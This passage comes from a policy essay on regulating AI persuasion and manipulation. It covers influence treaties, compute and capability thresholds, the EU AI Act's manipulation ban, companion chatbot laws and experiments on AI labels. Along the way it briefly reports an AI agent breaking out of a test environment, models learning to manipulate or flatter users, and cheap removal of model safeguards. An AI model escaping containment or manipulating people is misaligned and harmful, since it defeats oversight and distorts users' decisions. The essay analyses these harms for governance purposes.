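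Her list also leaves out the 1936 convention, a binding treaty on information. Governments were evidently able to write such a treaty, define false statements and work out who was responsible for a private station. The convention failed mainly because the countries its members were most worried about did not want to give up propaganda. Its failure is evidence that control was unwanted, but doesn't show that it was impossible.

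But a treaty can also fail among countries that want it, if they can't tell who is cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes a formula that helps to separate these explanations. Suppose two countries agree to stop running influence campaigns against each other, and the agreement ends for good if one of them catches the other cheating. Keeping to the agreement pays if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv

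Here G is what a country gains from cheating for one year, and v is how much better off it is in a year with the agreement than in a year without it. The chance of getting caught is ψ, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much a country cares about next year compared with this year. Cheating brings a single gain of G but risks losing v in every later year. Together, those later years count for δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, which gives the formula.

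If δ is 0.9, the later years together count nine times as much as this one. With a 90% chance of detection, the agreement holds as long as a year's cheating is worth no more than 8.1 times the agreement's yearly benefit, v. With a 5% chance, the limit falls to 0.45 times. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why detection matters so much. Even perfect detection won't deter a government that sees no benefit in the agreement, because v is then zero.

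The formula assumes that nobody ever raises a false alarm, which is unrealistic for influence. A government could easily mistake a domestic protest movement for a foreign campaign, or pretend to, and such false alarms would make an agreement still harder to maintain. The paper rates the obstacles to enforcing limits on AI development as "extreme", compared with "high" for nuclear non-proliferation. Those ratings are personal judgements about building AI, but covert influence would probably be at least as hard to police, because it leaves fewer physical traces than a data center.

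Both explanations apply today. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that global coordination fails because of politics, not a lack of foresight. The United States sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain its industry. China will not accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. China's objection shows that the two explanations can overlap, since inspection is difficult partly because governments refuse to allow it.

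Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on governing AI only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They can imagine an AI crisis that involves influence, such as a coup supported by mass-produced propaganda and fake videos of national leaders. Gradually slanted answers from a popular assistant would be much less likely to cause a crisis, because people may never notice the slant.

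Rivals can sometimes agree on conduct without controlling the technology behind it. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although both countries kept the ability to carry them out. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to make a similar promise to limit AI in influence operations. Such a promise would not require anyone to inspect a model, but each side would still have to detect the other's campaigns, and either might fail to keep its word.

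The weak record of treaties on information technology is a good reason not to expect one for AI influence soon, but national laws could still work. A country doesn't need China's consent to set rules for the assistants its citizens use, because a supplier that wants their business has to follow that country's laws. Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which already decides whether products are safe enough to sell. National rules could do far more about a company with a billion users than about a hostile army with its own copy of a model.

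## Controlling models through treaties, compute limits and capability thresholds

People who see general AI as a weapon usually want governments to control who can build the strongest models, much as they control who can build a bomb. Zweibelson asked for export controls and a non-proliferation regime, and other researchers have worked out what these would involve. Most of those researchers worry chiefly about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or escapes human control, so their proposals could be sensible but do little to limit AI's influence on minds. Before adopting them for that purpose, a government would need to know whether they would cover a persuasive model.

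### An agency and a treaty for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its danger. Inspectors could count this computation in operations, such as single additions and multiplications, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it.

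Companies would have to tell their government before a very large training run. Later they might also have to show that the run was acceptably safe, or get permission for it. Data centers would report how they used their chips, and an auditor could check the reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, which protects the company's secrets. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor whether countries followed the rules and help them share in the benefits of AI.

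Under the "Secure Chips Agreement", which Belfield proposes as a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors would carry out random checks. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can fill the role that uranium has in nuclear control, but Belfield points out that the supply of chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

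*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would block training runs above a set size, sellers would have to check who their customers were, and governments could cap chip production. The proposal aims to prevent harms including mass disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A regime like this would find large training runs, but a persuasive model doesn't require one. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model about as persuasive as an older commercial one without a large training run. The coded challenges wouldn't help, because an auditor would learn only that a chip is busy, not whether a model is learning chemistry or learning to win arguments. Running the finished model wouldn't attract much attention either. At about five cents each, a million conversations would take $50,000 worth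 of computing, a trivial amount of work for a large data center.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies more on threats than on inspections. TIME's summary of the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a country about to build an AI vastly smarter than people in virtually every domain. That AI might automate AI research and give its owner an ever-growing lead. Rivals would see this as an emergency and might threaten to disable the country's data centers with cyberattacks. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the expectation of an attack discourages every government from racing for supremacy.

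To make the threat believable, the United States would have to improve its cyberattack capabilities, watch rivals' AI programmes closely and make clear which projects would provoke a response. The strategy also includes non-proliferation, with officials tracking chips as they do uranium and limiting what the most advanced chips can do. Zweibelson regarded the temptation to strike first as one of the dangers of an AI race, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to use that temptation to slow the race.

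The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can find the target and the project is alarming enough to justify an attack. A race to superintelligence might meet both conditions, since it would probably need enormous data centers. A persuasion campaign can run on a few rented servers, and if someone disables them, the operators can start another copy elsewhere. Few governments would believe a threat to attack a major data center over a batch of fake posts, because the attack would be so disproportionate. Sabotage might deter a country from building the superhuman AI in Zweibelson's Taiwan story, but only because of the AI's general power, whether or not anyone planned to use it to influence people's minds.

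### Limits that AI companies agree on

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the companies building the strongest models limit themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

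Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent broke out of a test environment in September. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

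To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text and look at the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) before seeing it. If that probability, p, is always one half, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. In general,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Developers often quote the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further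 transformative abilities when the loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.7. At the recent pace, a developer would get from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it describes a model after pre-training and misses what post-training adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. The last column shows their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability.

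| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards smaller models with heavier and possibly less safe post-training. He proposes measuring capability after post-training, testing whether models can evade safety monitoring, and tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results.

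Limits on pre-training perplexity also have technical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a direct comparison misleading. A company could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

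Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think a shared dataset could solve the comparison problem and that companies could improve a flawed standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was lifted or broken.

Kaplan's main objection is even more serious for persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, apparently because of post-training, which a limit on loss would not restrict. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, and a model's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to how well it argues for a housing policy. None of Kaplan's replacement measures tests persuasion. His auditors could be more useful, because with access to a company's training rewards and system prompts, they could look directly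 for a political slant that outsiders have to infer from thousands of answers.

### A small persuader under the compute thresholds

Some laws already use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which gives its developer additional duties. The European Commission's guidelines also treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported the bill, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

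Suppose a campaign downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

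| Threshold | Operations | Position of the small model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | 10²³ | 7 times above |
| EU, high-impact | 10²⁵ | 14 times below |
| California | 10²⁶ | 139 times below |

The campaign then trains its copy to persuade, using 56,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. That adds about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original total. The campaign could also have the model draft 12 replies at every turn and send the most promising one, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Each conversation would then take more computation, but only when people use the model, so it doesn't count as training.

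The law is also hard to apply to whoever altered the copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and Gomes argues that the most dangerous changes are far too small to qualify. In one experiment, researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Rules about the finished product or its use might still apply to the campaign, but the compute threshold would not bring it to a regulator's attention.

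Compute thresholds can also miss strong models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that relied only on the Californian figure would miss them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring computation, because better algorithms may soon let developers build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Belfield had already conceded in 2024 that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

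A regulator could lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, although its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer companies an edge. He estimated that the leading models used about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some leading models had needed less than a tenth of his estimate.

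Even the lower threshold is 14 times too high to cover the small persuasive model. Lowering it to 10²³ would cover that model in principle, but would also cover a great many models that nobody has reason to fear. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering limits whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. That could keep a threshold up to date for general ability, but it wouldn't help with a skill that developers can add after initial training with so little computation.

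### Company thresholds for manipulation

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, whatever its size. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers decide in advance which capabilities would be too risky without enough safeguards. They then test their models for those capabilities and use the results to decide whether to release them.

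Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines it as manipulative ability that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. The misuse must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, DeepMind reviews whether it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks earlier.

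The definition covers a fraudster or a government that uses the model against other people. It doesn't fit influence by the supplier well, because nobody misused the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The definition also depends on the scale of harm, which a laboratory can hardly predict, since the same model might talk to a few thousand voters or to half a country. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, still calls the threshold "exploratory".

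OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe dangers from AI. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on use, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, because the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and whom they try to persuade. But a company can enforce rules on use only where it can see what its customers are doing, and such rules don't cover the company's own influence on users. If it also stops testing models for persuasion, the public may not learn until much later that its models have become more persuasive.

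The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assessing (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). This could lead companies to test for manipulation when they otherwise wouldn't. But it would normally miss small persuasive models, because the commitment covers only models classed as among the most capable. In practice, a model can avoid the manipulation assessment by falling below a compute threshold.

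### How to measure the threshold

A developer needs a reliable test, and the existing tests disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of AI persuasion on the same 15 models. In one, the model had to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, it played a con artist asking for donations, and in a third it tried to get its partner to say a codeword without noticing. Seven models came first on at least one test. Agreement between the rankings averaged only 0.25 for the eight most reliable tests, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero.

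Much of the disagreement came from tests of manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of fair persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play the codeword game at all, and the researchers scored refusals as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused openly, but when the researchers asked it to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated listener in 91% of cases, compared with 63% for the median model.

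A low score can therefore mean either that a model is unable to manipulate people or that it refuses to. If an assistant is available only through its supplier's service, refusals offer protection as long as they hold. They offer very little in an open-weight model, because people can remove them cheaply. So a developer should also test a version without safeguards before releasing a model for download.

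Most of these tests used another AI as the listener, which is cheap and allows experiments that would be unethical on people. But a model that fools GPT-4.1 mini might not fool a person. DeepMind tests its models on human participants, but King reports that success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a model that passed a test on investments would still need one on health.

The developer also has to choose a number. If the threshold were "twice as persuasive as skilled people", whether an AI exceeded it could depend on when persuasion was measured. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect immediately after the conversations was 12.9 points and the human persuaders' was 7.3, so the AI fell just short at 1.8 times. Months later, the effects were 1.9 and 0.4 points. The AI would then exceed the threshold, at almost five times, although its effect had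 nearly vanished and the human effect was too close to zero for the ratio to be meaningful. A useful threshold would need a minimum effect as well as a ratio, and a set time for measuring both.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a method from biological risk that might work better. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulated core part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. To test influence, developers could give two groups of inexperienced campaigners the same budget, give only one group the model, and count how many people each group has persuaded who are still persuaded after a month. Unlike in the usual persuasion experiments, the campaigners would have to find their own audience. Recipients would need to agree in advance to get the messages, so the test would still overestimate success with strangers.

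### What control of the strongest models could still do

The case for controlling the most capable models is stronger if persuasiveness grows with general ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that more capable models did better on most tests of fair persuasion, and that the models that most often declined to argue for false claims tended to argue for them best when they tried. Hackenburg and colleagues found in earlier experiments that a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Belfield thought training runs could be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. If the trend held that far, those four tenfold increases would add 6.4 points and raise a 13-point effect to about 19.

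That would matter in a close election, but it is nothing like the overnight conversion of Taiwan. The trend may also flatten, because much of the larger models' advantage came from basics such as staying on topic, which leading models already do well. But nobody has tested a superhuman AI, so a government that considers Zweibelson's scenario possible has a reason to want controls before one is tested.

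Most of the reasons for these controls are unrelated to persuasion. Belfield wants governments to examine models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually to decide whether a high-risk model may be released. If regulators build that system anyway, adding a test for manipulation would be fairly inexpensive. The system would also cover several of the companies whose assistants have the largest audiences, so a threshold on computation is more useful against suppliers than against armies or fraudsters.

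But the same controls could make people more dependent on those suppliers. Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to train the strongest models jointly, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies. Such a project could also leave many countries relying on models that share one set of political assumptions. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models would make countries without advanced chips more dependent on foreign services. A government worried about a foreign weapon might accept that dependence, but one worried about slanted answers would be making its own problem worse.

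Testing before release also cannot account for changes a developer makes afterwards, whatever threshold triggers the test. In July 2025, xAI moved Grok's answers to the political right just by editing its instructions. An inspector who had tested only the underlying model would have had no reason to expect the change.

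## Controlling conduct through bans on manipulation and disclosure rules

A rule about conduct applies regardless of how a developer trained the model or what instructions its operator later gave it. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a letter, a telephone or a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't distinguish a marketing email from a phishing email, but a court usually can, because it can find out who sent the email and where the money went. People who see general AI as one more information technology therefore tend to want governments to regulate how people use it rather than the technology itself.

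For influence on minds, this mostly means forbidding some methods of persuasion and making persuaders reveal something about themselves. The European Union does both.

### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and its first ban, in force since February 2025, is on harmful manipulation. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

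1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

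The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The guidelines also don't cover some new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

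A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past too quickly for viewers to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, for example with background sounds that make people anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A technique can count even if nobody intended it. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because people's feedback rewarded manipulation during training, which resembles the case of the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the supplier took suitable precautions. Suppliers can often excuse accidental falsehoods too if they warned users and built in safeguards, though less easily when the system is meant for health, education or elections.

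The distortion has to be substantial. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider its effect on one person if the AI tailored its messages to that person. They only have to prove that the technique was likely to mislead someone, not that it did. The Commission borrows this approach from consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts the customer's decision.

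The harm covered by Article 5 of the EU AI Act is usually physical, psychological or financial. One of the Commission's examples is a wellness chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. The ban would apply even if the supplier never intended this. It would not apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, bypassing the smoker's reasoning could be a process harm, but Article 5 also requires a harmful outcome. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective.

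### A loan sold with a false deadline

Suppose a woman needs €5,000 to replace her broken-down car. A lender's chatbot offers her a three-year loan at 39% interest and falsely tells her the offer ends in ten minutes. She accepts at once. A credit union would have lent her the money at 9%, so with monthly repayments the chatbot's loan costs her about €2,800 more.

This case probably meets every condition. The invented deadline is deceptive, and it deprives her of the time she needs to compare offers. For someone who has to borrow to replace a car, €2,800 is a significant loss. Even if the lender never told the chatbot to lie, the ban still applies if the chatbot learned to do so because its training rewarded sales and the lender took no precautions.

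If she is already deeply in debt, the lender may also be covered by a second ban, which forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if there is significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

If the best alternative were a loan at 38%, the same lie would cost her only about €100, and Article 5 probably would not apply. EU consumer law still could, because its ban on misleading and aggressive selling does not require significant harm.

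### A campaign bot with mostly true claims

Suppose a party's chatbot spends 15 minutes persuading an undecided voter to support the party's housing policy. It makes 37 factual claims, about as many as the unrestricted AI made in the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and 30 of them are true. The voter can't check them all, finds the case impressive and changes his vote.

The seven false claims might count as a deceptive technique, especially in an election, but the 30 true ones are harder to object to. It is also debatable whether the chatbot impaired his ability to make an informed decision, since the party could reply that he now knows more about housing.

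The case almost certainly fails on harm, because he has lost no money and suffered no injury or trauma. Even if the chatbot had made him miss the election by giving him the wrong date, his lost vote would not fit easily into any of the main kinds of harm in the guidelines. That lie might be punishable under election law, but probably not under Article 5.

If the chatbot talks to 500,000 people and changes the votes of 2% of them, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The Commission allows regulators to consider how many people a practice affects and its indirect effects on society. But it says that the effects on individuals must always be significant, and that regulators should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that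 profiling voters for political messages could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

EU law thus protects shoppers, but not voters, against small manipulations. The difference is reasonable because a court can work out what a bad loan cost the borrower but cannot establish that someone voted for the wrong party.

### A foreign operation with thousands of accounts

Suppose an intelligence service runs 5,000 AI personas that pose as citizens of a European country and argue against sending aid to a neighbour at war. Most readers see only a few of the posts. The personas are deceptive because readers think they are hearing from fellow citizens.

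It is harder to show that the posts distort anyone's behaviour. No single post does much, and any influence comes from the impression that many people agree. Regulators can consider cumulative effects, but they would still have to connect the posts to decisions that readers would not otherwise have made. Researchers would need a huge survey to detect such a small shift, and a regulator investigating a campaign after it ended would have no control group.

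Harm depends on what the posts lead people to do. If they incite attacks on a minority, the likely injuries are clearly significant. If they only make voters less willing to pay for aid, the campaign could succeed without causing any harm that Article 5 recognises.

Even a clear violation might go unpunished because the regulator would have to identify the operators. A fine of 7% of turnover would also do little to deter an intelligence service.

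### Rules for companion chatbots

China and several American states have written more specific rules for chatbots that form relationships with people. Many of these rules apply even when no one has suffered significant harm.

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users who show signs of dependence how long they have been talking. The chatbot must let users leave when they ask, without trying to keep the conversation going. If a user seems suicidal,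 the provider must intervene and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can also order a provider to stop offering the service. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to withdraw user-created companions from their chatbots Doubao and Qwen before the rules took effect. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Yuanbao, another large Chinese chatbot, also announced the suspension of its agent features.

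New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Only the state attorney general can enforce New York's, while California also lets individuals sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California requires companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human and to have a procedure for mental health crises. For minors, companies must also block sexual content and prompt regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

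About a dozen states had companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All of them require companies to direct suicidal users to help and to remind users that they are talking to AI, typically every three hours, though some states require the reminders only for minors. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). They go further than California's by also regulating how companies design chatbots to keep people engaged, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

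In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the New York and California laws. In this account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. The newer state laws narrow this gap somewhat, at least for children.

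Both countries' rules may miss much of the behaviour they are meant to address. China excludes work assistants and services that answer factual questions, and most of the American laws exempt virtual assistants and business software. Yet in the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, people who used AI for company mostly used general-purpose chatbots. A regulator might decide that a general assistant counts as a companion once it remembers a user's troubles and asks about them, but a supplier can argue that companionship isn't the assistant's main purpose. The main duties in the American laws also wouldn't stop an AI companion from telling a lonely adult whom to vote for.

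### Labels for political ads, chatbots and deepfakes

The EU handles political persuasion mainly through disclosure. Under its regulation on political advertising, an ad must be labelled as political and name its sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to target people online, the ad must also include an explanation of how the sponsor selected them, including any use of AI. The sponsor needs each person's explicit consent to use that data and may not profile people by sensitive characteristics.

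Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required suppliers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, has to label them. The campaign bot in the housing example would have to identify itself as AI. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that the political advertising regulation doesn't cover chatbots, so Europe's most detailed rules on political disclosure don't apply to the most persuasive kind of AI.

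In the United States, such rules must comply with the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. A ban on political deepfakes would require officials to distinguish lies from jokes, and a rule broad enough to forbid Ken Paxton's video of a dancing John Cornyn might also forbid satire. A labelling rule is easier to defend because the campaign can still publish the video, and viewers learn that it is AI-generated.

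Labels can still burden speech. A label might make viewers distrust an accurate message because AI helped produce it, or cover so much of the screen that they can't follow a joke. How serious this objection is depends on how labels affect viewers.

### Whether a label weakens the message

Telling people that a message comes from AI seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about public policies that shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some messages were labeled as written by AI, some as written by a person, and some had no label. Nearly 95% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much their views shifted.

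In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested AI labels on 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive before. The chatbot's instructions were to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

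| What participants saw | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed even though almost everyone noticed it, most likely because it gave them no new information. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to AI. The instructions were new information, and people who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages.

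Some older studies seem to contradict the finding on AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people may rate an argument lower because they think AI wrote it and still move towards its position.

Labels probably matter more on social media, where people often can't tell who or what made a post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made posts seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Labels can also mislead. In an experiment in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labelling AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with images made by people. They apparently thought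 the label described whether the claim was true, although it only described where the image came from.

### What disclosure can still achieve

The experiments don't refute Harari's case for a law requiring AI to identify itself. A label can protect people from grieving with an invented widow or confiding in an invented friend, even if it doesn't make an argument about rent control any less persuasive.

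To weaken persuasion, a law would have to require a bot to reveal its purpose. The housing bot might have to open by saying which party is paying for it and what it has been told to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding this disclosure to the AI label and suggest the political advertising rules as a model. They tested disclosing the purpose, the method and the order to hide the goal together, so it isn't clear which of these made people wary. The order to hide the goal may have been the most alarming part, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose. People might also learn to ignore the notice, as many do with cookie banners.

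The notice would hurt honest persuaders. In the experiment, it made people consider the campaign's methods less acceptable and want harsher penalties for the campaign. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose half its effect, while a group that hid its purpose would lose nothing. A campaign could also argue in court that such a damaging notice amounts to a penalty on its speech. The obvious reply is that people were reacting to true information about what the campaign was doing, and that persuasion has a weak claim to protection if it works only while its purpose is hidden.

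Disclosure also creates evidence. If the party has to file its chatbot's instructions with an election authority, journalists and opponents can check them against what the chatbot tells voters. Proving that a filing is false is much easier than proving that the chatbot distorted a voter's decision, because nobody has to measure what happened in the voter's mind.

### Covert actors

An intelligence service that has invented 5,000 citizens will not label them as AI. Worse, if people learn to treat unlabelled posts as human, labelling other AI content could make the invented citizens more believable. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which the effect of unlabelled images suggests that this risk is real.

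Supporters of conduct rules can reply that a covert campaign still depends on people and companies within reach of the law. The Russian operation in Latin America paid local researchers, and the Iranian one needed editors to publish its articles. A duty to name the sponsor of political work would give such people a reason to ask who is paying them. It would also give platforms a simple ground for removing accounts, since they would not have to decide whether a post is harmful or false.

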